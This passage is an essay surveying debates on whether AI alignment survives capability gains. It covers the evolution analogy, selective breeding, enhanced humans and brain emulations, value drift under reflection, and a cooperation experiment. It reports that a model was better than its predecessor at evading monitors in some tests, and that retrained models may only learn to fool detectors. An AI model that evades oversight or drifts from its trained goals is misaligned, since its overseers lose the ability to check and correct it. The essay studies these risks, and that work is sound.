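belief now = P(leap) × belief after a leap + P(no leap) × belief after no leap

Suppose someone puts a 30% chance on a general tendency towards leaps before considering the human case, and would drop to 5% if humans had shown no leap. If she thought the human leap was 99% certain to happen, seeing it should raise her estimate to only 30.3%. If she had put the chance of the human leap at 60%, seeing it should raise her estimate to about 47%. Mowshowitz is right that, on his assumptions, the human leap must be some evidence of a general tendency, and Pope may be right that it is almost none. Its strength as evidence depends on how inevitable the leap was, which we can't determine from a single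 history.

Mowshowitz is less convincing about abruptness than about the larger danger. If AI research speeds itself up over several years, developers will be able to examine intermediate systems, an opportunity that had no counterpart in natural selection. He replies that experiments on those systems help only if their results still apply to much more capable ones, and Pope cannot assume they will, because that is what he needs to prove.

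He finds the point about separate training runs no more comforting. If a mind's values depend on the details of its training and data, they could change each time developers alter those details to build a more capable system. Pope's argument removes one piece of evidence that alignment will fail, but it doesn't show that alignment is likely to last.

### Learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but disagrees that culture explains the whole leap in human capabilities. In a comment that Mowshowitz singled out, he observed that humans can learn autonomously and that the language models of the time could not. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without new data from outside.

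AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could improve in the same way. Pope gives a general recipe for this kind of learning:

1. Produce many outputs from a model.
2. Score them with some process that can tell better from worse.
3. Train the model on the better ones, and repeat.

The recipe works as long as the scores track real quality. In chess the rules always determine who won, and software can check formal proofs, but no quick test shows which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. Pope therefore expects the process to stall in most practical fields.

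Byrnes thinks this underrates human judgement. People built mathematics for centuries without proof-checking software because they could judge whether an idea was plausible and fitted with others, and their judgement improved with practice. He argues that open-ended progress requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Pope explains how culture passes ideas from person to person but says little about how people select and build on them. An AI that could do all of this in any field might go far beyond human knowledge, as people today have gone far beyond what the ancient Egyptians knew.

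Autonomous learning differs from an AI redesigning AI. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge. The transition to autonomous learning also need not be sudden. Byrnes would bet that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, which he expects people to squander. Other commenters replied that a sudden jump would require a large, unexpected improvement in algorithms, and they saw no reason to expect one in autonomous learning more than anywhere else.

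Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not yet combine these abilities to any significant degree. The growth in METR's time horizons since then doesn't show whether this has changed, because he was asking whether a system can discover that one of its beliefs is wrong, permanently correct it and keep building on the correction.

He replaces the evolution analogy with one that compares the human genome to the code developers write, and learning within a lifetime to the training of a model. Evolution then corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings. To fill the developers' role, he invents Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a learning brain and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food when hungry. She tests the design in Africa, finds that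 it works and leaves.

When Ev returns in 2025, people still have the same drives, but they satisfy them with ice cream, video games and social media. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them or to alter their attention. Humans caused most of the changes in their circumstances themselves, so Ev's tests in the original environment could not have covered those changes.

This story avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs, since Ev designs a learner that keeps learning, as Byrnes expects future AI to do. But much of it depends on Ev leaving her creation alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a system as it runs and intervene. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important, but he doubts that people could always follow what a system was doing if it generated new ideas faster than they could understand them.

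### Whether humans failed at fitness

The second claim assumes that humans ended up with goals that don't match what evolution selected for. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the argument that alignment does not happen by default, because this mismatch occurred in the one known case of a process creating an intelligence. Some critics deny that there is a mismatch.

Jacob Cannell has argued that evolution solved its alignment problem, roughly on the grounds that humans are extraordinarily numerous for a large animal and that people and their livestock make up nearly all the mammal biomass on land. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* adds that most people want children, not just sex. Many go through costly and unpleasant fertility treatment to have them, so they seem to be using their intelligence to reproduce.

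Population size, however, is an awkward measure of how well humans pursue genetic fitness. Fitness compares an individual with others in the same population, so a species' average fitness cannot rise just because the species grows. Defenders of the analogy also argue that if people really pursued fitness, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether the reader would agree to die and be replaced by something made of the same atoms that spread the reader's genes as effectively as possible. He expects that most people would find this abhorrent. He would happily accept a similar replacement that pursued his own considered values, so his objection isn't to dying.

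One side points out that humans have reproduced successfully so far, and the other that few humans have fitness as their ultimate goal. Both are correct, but the second fact matters more for predicting AI, because a system's ultimate goal affects what it does with options it has never had before. It is still unclear how harmful the mismatch between human goals and fitness will be. Birth rates have fallen in many countries, but selection continues, and people with a stronger desire for children may become more common.

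Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target of selection. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, he treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection acts on a trait. In his view, selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and people still have them. He accepts a weaker form of the evolution argument and has described one way in which human values drift. His objection matters for AI because training also favours particular behaviours in particular situations. Whether a trained model has "failed" then depends on whether the standard is those behaviours or a general goal that an observer reads into them.

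Yudkowsky notes that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness long after people took up farming, once technology had advanced a long way. If that reading is right, decades of good behaviour from increasingly capable AI would not rule out a later failure. But on the same reading, the human failure was gradual, which gives little support to the idea that alignment breaks at the moment capability leaps.

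### Breeders, teachers and developers

No one directed natural selection, whereas AI developers choose the training data, decide what to reward and can stop to correct mistakes. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a critique of the 2025 book's fourth chapter, argues that this makes training more like dog breeding, in which breeders control the animals' living conditions and select for the behaviour they want. According to the critique, dogs have developed strong hormonal responses to human faces and have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline stress hormones than wolves, and the breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression.

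Barnett's golden retriever raised a similar point, but the critique goes on to ask which parts of AI training each analogy captures:

| Process | What decides the reward | How changes happen | Can it instil an abstract goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Survival and reproduction | Random variation over generations | Very hard to encode in genes |
| Selective breeding | The breeder | Random variation over generations | Very hard to encode in genes |
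| Human learning | Mostly fixed innate drives | Fine adjustments throughout life | Yes, but innate rewards may work against it |
| AI training | The developer | Fine adjustments after each batch of examples | It can teach the concept; making it a motive is harder |

According to the critique, AI training combines a breeder's control over rewards with the fine adjustments of a learning brain, and natural selection has neither. Parents can't stop a child's brain from sometimes rewarding cruelty or cheating, but developers can change what training rewards, although they can also choose badly. For instance, if training partly aimed to make conversations enjoyable, chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions may be doing what their developers rewarded.

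Even successful breeding for affection offers limited reassurance. In the critique, superintelligent dogs replace humanity with better owners, who love and play with them more than people ever did. The dogs would still have the affection that breeders selected for, but it might not be affection for humanity. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has considered a hypothetical programme to breed humans for friendliness. He thought that if the smartest of the friendly people ran it carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's human level. This is a guess, since nobody has run such a programme, but an intelligent selector makes a late failure more plausible than an early one.

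Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that humans lack a fitness drive because ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't connect rewards to it. AI models, by contrast, are exposed to descriptions of human values throughout their training. One objection is that ancestral humans did understand what grandchildren were. Wanting many grandchildren would have tracked fitness far better than wanting sex, food and status, yet the latter usually dominate. If a missing concept were the whole explanation, people should have evolved to plan mainly for grandchildren.

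One answer is that genes have no simple way to attach a reward to a concept that a brain will learn years later, whereas training can operate on a network that has already learned the concept. This is probably the most important difference for the second claim, because it would mean that the human failure resulted from limits on what genes can encode. The answer is still incomplete, because understanding a value does not make a system act on it. A model can describe kindness perfectly and also imitate cruel characters. The critique of the book accepts this and says that connecting such concepts to motives across all situations remains difficult.

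Yudkowsky and Soares know that gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a model's settings, is not natural selection. *Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, lists this difference among the questions the chapter addresses. In 2022 Soares had already granted that humans have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust their training. He was still pessimistic because he thought the proposals at the time avoided the central problem. At least one reader has complained that the online material doesn't answer the argument from selective breeding.

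In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional defender of the evolution analogy accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He considers the differences irrelevant to the lesson he draws, because researchers still don't know what program their training builds inside a network. His argument is strongest when researchers can observe only a model's outward behaviour, since several different motives could have produced it. It weakens to the extent that researchers learn to inspect or shape those motives.

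### Whether alignment or capability generalizes further

Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Beren Millidge argues the opposite, on the grounds that people find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. If developers can teach an AI human preferences at all, they can teach it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. Its understanding of what people want could then stay ahead of its abilities, and it could ask when unsure.

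This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to know what people want. Soares can agree, because his doubt is about whether that knowledge will control what the AI does. Byrnes raises the same doubt and asks whether an AI would stay obedient as its own learning changed it. As it discovers new options and revises its ideas, a motive such as "be helpful" may come to apply to situations its developers never considered. A person's values can likewise shift over decades in ways that nobody could have predicted from her answers to a few questions at twenty.

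Byrnes considers three ways the optimists could still be right. First, people might take part in every step of the AI's learning and clarify their wishes as they go. He thinks people used models this way when he wrote, but doubts that it will last. Second, the AI's good motives might persist because it applies its inventiveness only to the task and not to its own goals. He is undecided about this. Third, developers might manage to make the intended goal an explicit one. He gives this some chance, but notes that the human case provides no precedent because Ev never tried it.

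Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. For example, training a model on human ratings should work about as well after developers change how they balance model size against data. A new architecture might require adjustments, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are an exception because they depend on its structure. He suggests testing this by combining a randomly chosen technique and advance and measuring whether alignment gets worse.

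Mowshowitz accepts the lack of interference as some good news, since researchers could have found the opposite. But all the advances on the list produced systems of broadly similar ability, and the worry is about far more capable systems. Pope replies that he was arguing only that AI-led research would not by itself break alignment, and that he left open whether something else might.

Another objection, from a commenter on Soares's essay, concerns the link between the two kinds of generalization. Accurate scientific thinking may well have a common logical structure, and so may the consistent pursuit of goals. Soares's argument requires AI systems to acquire the second structure before, or around the same time as, they become superhuman at science. The commenter compares this reasoning to that of someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy were equivalent and concluded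 that people with plenty of energy would soon create plenty of matter. The equivalence is real, but the conclusion is false because creating even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Similarly, if science can advance a long way before goal pursuit becomes strong enough to override trained restraint, people could use capable systems for some time without a left turn.

### The four questions applied to evolution

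Human evolution gives a reasonably clear account of how goals can diverge from what was selected for. A process that selects for results can produce drives that merely accompanied those results in the original conditions, and new options can make it possible to satisfy the drives without producing the results. The best-supported explanation for the leap in human capability is that knowledge accumulated through culture. A more speculative explanation is that the leap came from a general property of intelligence.

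AI training shares part of the first link, since developers also reward behaviour without being able to see directly what motive produced it. Unlike natural selection, they can choose the rewards, use concepts the model already has and intervene when something goes wrong. The cultural link hardly applies to current training, though something like it would apply to AI systems that accumulate their own discoveries.

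Selective breeding and child-rearing are just as good as evolution as analogies for AI training. Each shares features with AI training that natural selection lacks, and both give milder predictions about how advanced AI will behave. As a commenter pointed out to Soares, any workable approach to alignment will exploit at least one difference between evolution and AI. Citing evolution alone therefore can't show which approaches will fail.

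Even severe critics of the evolution argument usually accept its weakest conclusion, that selecting minds by some criterion can produce minds with goals other than meeting it. Human evolution is enough to show this, since a single counterexample refutes the claim that training for a result guarantees a mind that wants that result.

We can learn much less about likelihood from human evolution. Laplace's rule applies only if human evolution and AI training belong to the same class, which is disputed. Everyone in the debate already knew about the human case, so it isn't new evidence. Unlike in 2005, researchers can now study trained AI systems directly. Some critics compare continued reliance on evolution to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars, even after detailed reports from that war have arrived. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI systems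 studied so far precede any large jump in capability, but they at least have the same kind of training as the systems people want to predict.

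## Enhanced humans as a model for enhanced AI

Another common analogy for advanced AI is a decent person whose intelligence is raised far beyond any human's. The question is whether she would stay decent. Unlike the analogy to natural selection, which produced minds whose goals differed from what it had selected for, this one starts with a mind whose goals are already good.

If a decent person stayed decent after her abilities were greatly enhanced, a well-behaved AI might also stay well behaved as it became more capable. If she didn't, we couldn't assume that starting with a good AI guarantees ending with one. We would learn more from a failure than from a success, because a person who stayed decent might have done so through something an AI lacks, such as a human capacity for empathy.

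Nobody has run this experiment, so people argue about it from what they know of brains, upbringing and power. They also picture different versions of it, from a researcher slightly cleverer than Einstein to a mind that controls galaxies.

### Inheriting good motives

Bostrom's method of prediction by inheritance depends on whether enhanced humans keep their original motives. It applies most clearly to whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. Bostrom warned that the person's motives might not survive the copying or any later enhancement.

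Bostrom also gives a reason to expect better results from starting with a human mind than from building an AI from scratch. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains would look much alike even under a microscope. He thinks their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, whereas an AI might care about nothing except counting grains of sand. He concedes that seemingly small differences can still have large effects.

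In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a strategy called "augmentation" that uses the same idea. Developers would start with a system whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human, and make it smarter. According to the philosopher John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), this is one of four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. The other three are writing the motives in directly, confining the system's ambitions to a narrow task, and giving it a procedure for working out what people would want.

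Augmentation looks attractive if the other methods prove too hard, but developers may not get to choose. A team that builds an AI from scratch has no human to enhance. If enhancing people were the only way to reach superintelligence, augmentation would be the only method available.

Danaher thinks repeated enhancement could exaggerate minor flaws, so it matters a great deal who is enhanced. He contrasts a superintelligent Florence Nightingale with a superintelligent Hitler. Even someone who started out benevolent could change. A very rational person might become convinced that it is wrong to bring anyone into existence and conclude that the best outcome is for humanity to die out.

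*Superintelligence 14*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, adds that emulations would probably have human desires "at least at the start". One member of the group argued that an engineered AI that had been tested for years would be safer to enhance than an emulation, because its developers could trace its values.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on modest enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become misaligned as it grows more capable, but they are much more hopeful about people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they propose making human researchers smarter so they can solve the alignment problem. They argue that today's scientists can't reliably tell a real solution from a mistaken one, much as alchemists couldn't tell that their methods would never make gold. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician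 John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and expect an idea to work only when it would.

They describe humans as "pre-aligned". The smartest people alive have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI trained to sound human differs enormously from humans in how it thinks and what it wants.

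Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers would only need to be clever enough to design a stable, aligned AI. They would not have to keep their own minds intact while growing into superintelligences millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the remaining problems of incentives and coordination to be manageable if the participants start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They also think the work could take decades, and that AI companies would have to shut down first.

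This is consistent with their pessimism about AI because the plan avoids most of the jump in capability. It leaves open whether a decent person would stay decent in the extreme version of the experiment.

Other supporters of enhancement point to physical limits that would keep the changes small. A person has one skull, one pair of hands and one voice, and she can't rewrite her own neurons by thinking about them. Someone who added helpful gene variants or implant connections a few at a time could probably guess how large each step would be. These reasons apply least to brain emulations, because no skull limits their size and engineers could alter them however they liked.

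### Millidge on why people are harder to align

Beren Millidge, who expects alignment in AI to generalize well, argued the opposite in November 2025. He considers a much larger programme than the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Clinics would create vast numbers of embryos from lab-grown eggs and sperm, select or edit them for intelligence over several rounds, and bring the best to term in artificial wombs. A trillion dollars a year, on the order of spending on AI data centres, would pay for ten million children at roughly $100,000 each. He estimates that the technology is 15 to 30 years from wide use, and the first children would need about 20 more years to grow up.

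Society would come to depend on these people, so everyone else would need to be confident of their goodwill. Millidge considers humans a bad starting point because they have innate drives for power, pleasure, status and survival. Some clever people are sociopaths who can plan elaborate betrayals and behave well while anyone is watching. Wealth or power also often corrupts people who had seemed decent.

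He also thinks developers have far better means of correcting an AI than society has of correcting enhanced people. Developers know the AI's learning algorithm, control its training data and can read its written reasoning. They also have tools that partly decode its internal states without the AI noticing. They can pause it, return it to an earlier version, run copies through different experiments and retrain any that behave badly. A brain scanner reveals much less about a person's intentions, and the person knows they are being scanned. If a tenth of the enhanced children turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, society could hardly delete them, and it would have no earlier version of them to restore or retrain.

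Once developers have aligned one AI model, they can run identical copies of it everywhere, but every enhanced person would be different. Clinics would try to select for good character as well as intelligence. They would need to know how genes affect character in people more extreme than any who have lived, but genetic studies include very few people even near that extreme. Each new experiment would take about 20 years. Millidge concludes that if we can't align AI systems, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. The one advantage he sees in enhancing humans is that we would have decades longer to prepare.

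### Which premises they dispute

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different plans. Yudkowsky and Soares want modestly enhanced researchers, ideally many of them, to work on one problem inside a well-designed institution. Millidge is considering millions of people far more capable than any living human, and nobody could reliably select their character. Someone could consistently support the research plan and oppose Millidge's programme.

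Millidge disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much inspection is worth. His tools make a more capable AI safer only if they still work on it, and he admits that a model that stops misbehaving after repeated retraining may only have learned to fool the detector. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, which suggests that inspection could become less useful as capability grows. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather start with a mind that needs less inspection, but they would still have to choose which researchers to enhance, and a clever sociopath can fake altruism.

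They also disagree about where human values come from. Yudkowsky and Soares connect prosocial motives with a shared brain architecture. Millidge argues that the moral values people most want AI to have are mainly cultural. He says societies developed them because groups need cooperation, and people pass them on largely through language. He concludes that a language model can learn these values from text, and that having a human brain gives no special access to them.

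Each view explains something that the other can't easily explain. People a thousand years ago had much the same brains as we do, but many of their values would appal us, which suggests that culture matters a lot. Sociopaths grow up with the same culture and language as everyone else, and can often describe its moral rules well, but don't care about them. This suggests that learning a value from language is not enough to make someone act on it, which is what Byrnes worries about in AI. Perhaps people need an innate concern for others before a culture's moral rules can motivate them. If so, an enhanced person would probably keep that concern, though her ideas of right and wrong might change, while an AI could learn all the rules and still lack the concern.

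An AI might not need human motives to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares an AI with alien motives to image-recognition models. Altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool these models, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike the ones they learned from. An AI with alien motives might be reliable in the same way. The essay's author is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but shares their alarm at depending on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

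### Side effects and new options

Enhancement could most simply change someone's values by damaging her brain. Injuries can change a person's character, and a procedure that reorganises a healthy brain might do the same. A forum commenter who had reviewed the animal research described experiments that gave mice extra neurons. Their brains were larger but badly disordered, and they were unusually aggressive and antisocial. In an emulation, small errors could accumulate. Such changes have little to do with intelligence itself, so a careful enough procedure might avoid them.

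Enhancement might also let people tamper with their own rewards. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a patient who discovered that an electrode in her thalamus produced erotic sensations, and who pressed its button so often that she neglected all her obligations. The author expects most such traps to disable people, which limits the danger to others, and worries more about subtler changes such as a loss of empathy for outsiders.

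A more speculative essay, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, proposes that value drift limited how intelligent humans evolved to be, because extra mental development would have taken them further from the goals that evolution favoured. If true, this would be some evidence that AI systems face a similar trade-off. The author reaches the hypothesis by rejecting one alternative, that high intelligence requires a genetic precision that mutations usually spoil. But other explanations are possible, such as the difficulty of giving birth to a child with a larger head.

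A person can also behave differently without any change in her values. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He warns that even an AI trying to help could give people power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a remark that humans are "safe" only in the sense that they have passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

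Arbital's *Context disaster* describes a similar problem in AI. A smarter AI chooses from a wider range of plans, and the one it rates highest may be much worse for people than the one it used to choose. If developers trained away a bad behaviour early on without removing the underlying tendency, the tendency could return later in a form that their fix doesn't block.

Whether enhanced people would stay decent depends on why people are decent now. In the comment thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one participant argued that most people care about others for their own sake, and that life would be terrible if everyone were like the 1% or so who don't. Another replied that people are mostly selfish toward everyone but family and friends, and that they obey laws and keep promises because they will have to deal with the same people again. Someone who is decent mainly because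 she needs other people's cooperation loses that reason if she becomes powerful enough to do without it, but someone who cares about others for their own sake still has a reason to be decent.

### Reflection that undermines old values

A more intelligent person would probably also think harder about her values, and might reject some of them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine a type of argument that could lead her to do so. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats a moral value in the same way:

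1. Natural selection shaped the value.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore we have no justification for the value.

Some philosophers use the argument against a particular value, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that humans matter more than other animals. Others use it against morality as a whole. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial. But an unsound argument can still change the values of people who accept it.

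Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with AI and describe how such a change could spread. A system might learn to reject prejudice against other species because it stems from tribal instincts. It might then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Developers could try to keep these arguments out of its training data, but a capable system might notice the omission and infer that the arguments would justify changing its values. Good behaviour in training would not rule out a later change in values either. Dale and Saad compare the system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who has doubts but doesn't pursue them until she reaches a more open environment.

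Such a change may be an improvement. Someone who thought carefully about her desire for revenge and gave it up might be a better person for it, but anyone who had predicted her behaviour from her earlier values would still have been wrong.

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among humans' built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter on Dai's post disagreed, arguing that reflection can lead almost anywhere and that gut instinct is the real safety check. For example, a person might conclude from a grand theory that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. If the commenter is right, the danger depends on which abilities are enhanced. A procedure that strengthened her reasoning but left her instincts unchanged would make it easier for her to argue herself out of them.

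*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* predicts that enhancement will make values more stable, because intelligence improves introspection and people who understand their own minds can guide how their values change. It acknowledges that most people do this badly today, for example when they are newly powerful, and suggests choosing candidates with long careers of helping others. One commenter would also look for people who had kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. The commenter worries that kindness without a commitment to existing people could lead to a theory under which they should be replaced with happier beings.

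### Small differences under strong optimization

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a problem that could arise even if enhancement left a person's values unchanged. The essay starts from Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by slightly different values could be worth almost nothing. For instance, a powerful AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever.

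The argument relies on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimizes for it. Two people who agree about every familiar choice can still disagree completely about the best possible world.

Suppose Ann and Ben both value pleasure and contact with reality. Ann scores a world as pleasure + 0.9 × reality. Ben thinks each is worthless without the other, so he scores it as pleasure × reality. Offered a world with 6 units of each or a world with 4 units of pleasure and 5 of reality, both prefer the first. Ann scores the two worlds 11.4 and 8.5, and Ben scores them 36 and 20. But if Ann can divide 100 units as she likes, she puts all of them into pleasure. Ben scores that world at zero, while he would have scored an even split at 2,500.

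The outcome depends on how their values differ. A small difference becomes a disaster when one person neglects something the other considers essential, but may matter little when they only weigh the same things differently. For example, if Ben had used 0.9 × pleasure + reality, he would have scored Ann's choice at 90 out of a possible 100. Carlsmith also says that anyone who uses the argument needs to explain much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

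Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's argument about AI wouldn't also apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience indefinitely, or with living in a simulation that feels perfect, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost nearly all its value. Similarly, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, may be like a negative utilitarian, who cares about preventing suffering, in most other ways. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might empty it to prevent suffering.

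Soares has predicted that the first AI minds will have many conflicting motives, and that their eventual goals will depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes humans too. A person with a false belief about the world can correct it when her predictions fail. Yudkowsky holds that nothing comparable corrects a mind's choice of goals. Carlsmith points out that, if so, human reflection on goals would be just as unconstrained as an AI's.

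Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even herself after a book has slightly changed her outlook. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He believes that many people would do far better with such power than an AI that only wanted paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as dictator of the universe. He suggests that if small differences between people turn out not to be disastrous, we learn something about how exact an AI's values need to be. The argument also barely applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, because a researcher slightly cleverer than Einstein would still be far from able to remake the universe.

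### How enhancement could lower or raise the risk

In 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, published two lists of ways it could affect the risk from AI. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants them, and does not assume that traits such as kindness would also improve.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the reasons for optimism about the effect of human intelligence amplification (HIA) on existential risk (X-risk). Benson-Tilsen doubts that making people less intelligent would make the world safer. It would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so he concludes that an increase would probably help. He also argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do, just as healing a patient with surgery takes much more knowledge than cutting the patient open. The other reasons are that prosperity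 created by smarter people would weaken the motive to build dangerous AI, and that widespread enhancement would help the majority restrain a reckless minority.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the reasons for pessimism, though Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them. Enhanced people might speed up AI research more than they speed up persuasion and lawmaking, which depend less on difficult new ideas. The first users might be unusually reckless, since cautious people would wait. If the first generation formed a close community, its members might all make the same mistakes.

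Another worry is that people would become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. With an adult's self-control as well, she wouldn't do much harm, but without it the result would be disastrous, even though her wishes would be no worse than before. Society might also find enhanced people hard to influence, because its ways of teaching values, detecting lies and punishing bad behaviour developed around ordinary minds. AI developers have a similar problem if they designed their tests and safeguards for less capable models.

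In a comment on the second list, Dai suggested that good strategic judgment has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Assuming his IQ is 145, he estimated that about 11 million people are smarter than he is, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. After another commenter questioned the figure, he gave new estimates ranging from 1 million to 7.5 million. His inference works only if those people should be worried about AI. Someone who thinks the risk is small would see their lack of concern as a sign that they have good judgment.

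### The same mind, or a new one

The comparison with AI looks different for a living person and for an emulation:

| | Modestly enhanced adult | Enhanced brain emulation | More capable AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of the mind | The same person, with her memories and habits | A copy of a person, which engineers can alter | Often a new model from a separate training run |
| Source of values | Innate drives, upbringing and culture | The same, if the copying works | Human writing and the developers' training |
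| Means of inspection | Her record, conversation and crude brain scans | Complete access to the software, without necessarily understanding it | Complete access to the model, its written reasoning and partly reliable tools for decoding its internal states |
| Speed of change | Probably slow, within the limits of a human body | As fast as computers and engineers allow | A new model every few months |

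A brain emulation would combine advantages claimed for both enhanced humans and AI. It would start with human motives, which are the reason Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced people. Engineers could also pause it, copy it and restore earlier versions, and these abilities are much of Millidge's case for AI. But engineers could enhance an emulation far more quickly than a person, which would make its human motives harder to rely on.

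Continuity is the weakest part of the analogy with AI. The thought experiment follows one person through a change, but developers often train a new model from scratch, as Pope noted, instead of enlarging an existing one. The new model may share designers and much of its training data with the old one, but it has to learn its values again.

Embryo selection doesn't fit that phrase either, because it produces a new, more intelligent child and leaves the parents unchanged. The parents' good character is evidence about the child's character only to the extent that genes and upbringing pass it on. Millidge's programme therefore resembles a succession of AI models more closely than enhancing the decent person in the original experiment does, although the children would still have human brains.

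A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* regards making a new mind from scratch as an extremely dangerous way to "self-improve". The commenter recommends changing small parts one at a time, while an earlier version stays behind to examine each change and undo it if necessary. Developers do something closer to this when they continue training an existing model, so we can ask whether the model has kept its values. A fresh training run produces a new model, so we have to ask instead whether similar training will produce similar values in a more capable system. We would still have to answer that question even if we knew that a decent person would stay decent at any level of intelligence.

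## Evidence from people and societies that gained ability or power

No experiment has made a decent person vastly more intelligent, but researchers have studied smaller parts of the problem. Economists have compared how people with different scores on reasoning tests treat one another, and doctors have followed patients whose medicine changed what they wanted. In a few historical cases, small groups arrived somewhere with a large advantage and used it.

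### Why smarter players cooperate

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2019, gave players these payoffs:

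| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

Students at the University of Warwick took a test of abstract reasoning. On a later day they played a game against others with similar scores, without being told how the researchers had formed the groups. After each round there was a 75% chance that the game would continue with the same partner; otherwise, the players moved on to new partners. The project had 792 participants, including some whom the researchers sorted by personality instead or did not sort at all.

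High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. By the end, the high-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low-scoring groups about 40%. The low scorers were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points and often ended a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to carry out a strategy consistently. In a different game, where breaking the arrangement brought no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated about equally.

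Kindness doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. High scorers were also at least as quick as low scorers to punish a partner who defected. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation, but the effect soon faded.

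In another version, the chance of a further round was only 50%, and cooperation was low in both groups apart from one unusual session. To see why the length of the game matters, suppose every partner either always defects, or cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. With a 75% chance of continuing, a player can expect three more rounds after the current one, and she does better by starting with cooperation if more than about 16% of partners are the cooperative kind. With a 50% chance, she can expect only one more round, and the share has to exceed 38%. If she knows that the current round is the last, defecting earns more however trustworthy her partner is.

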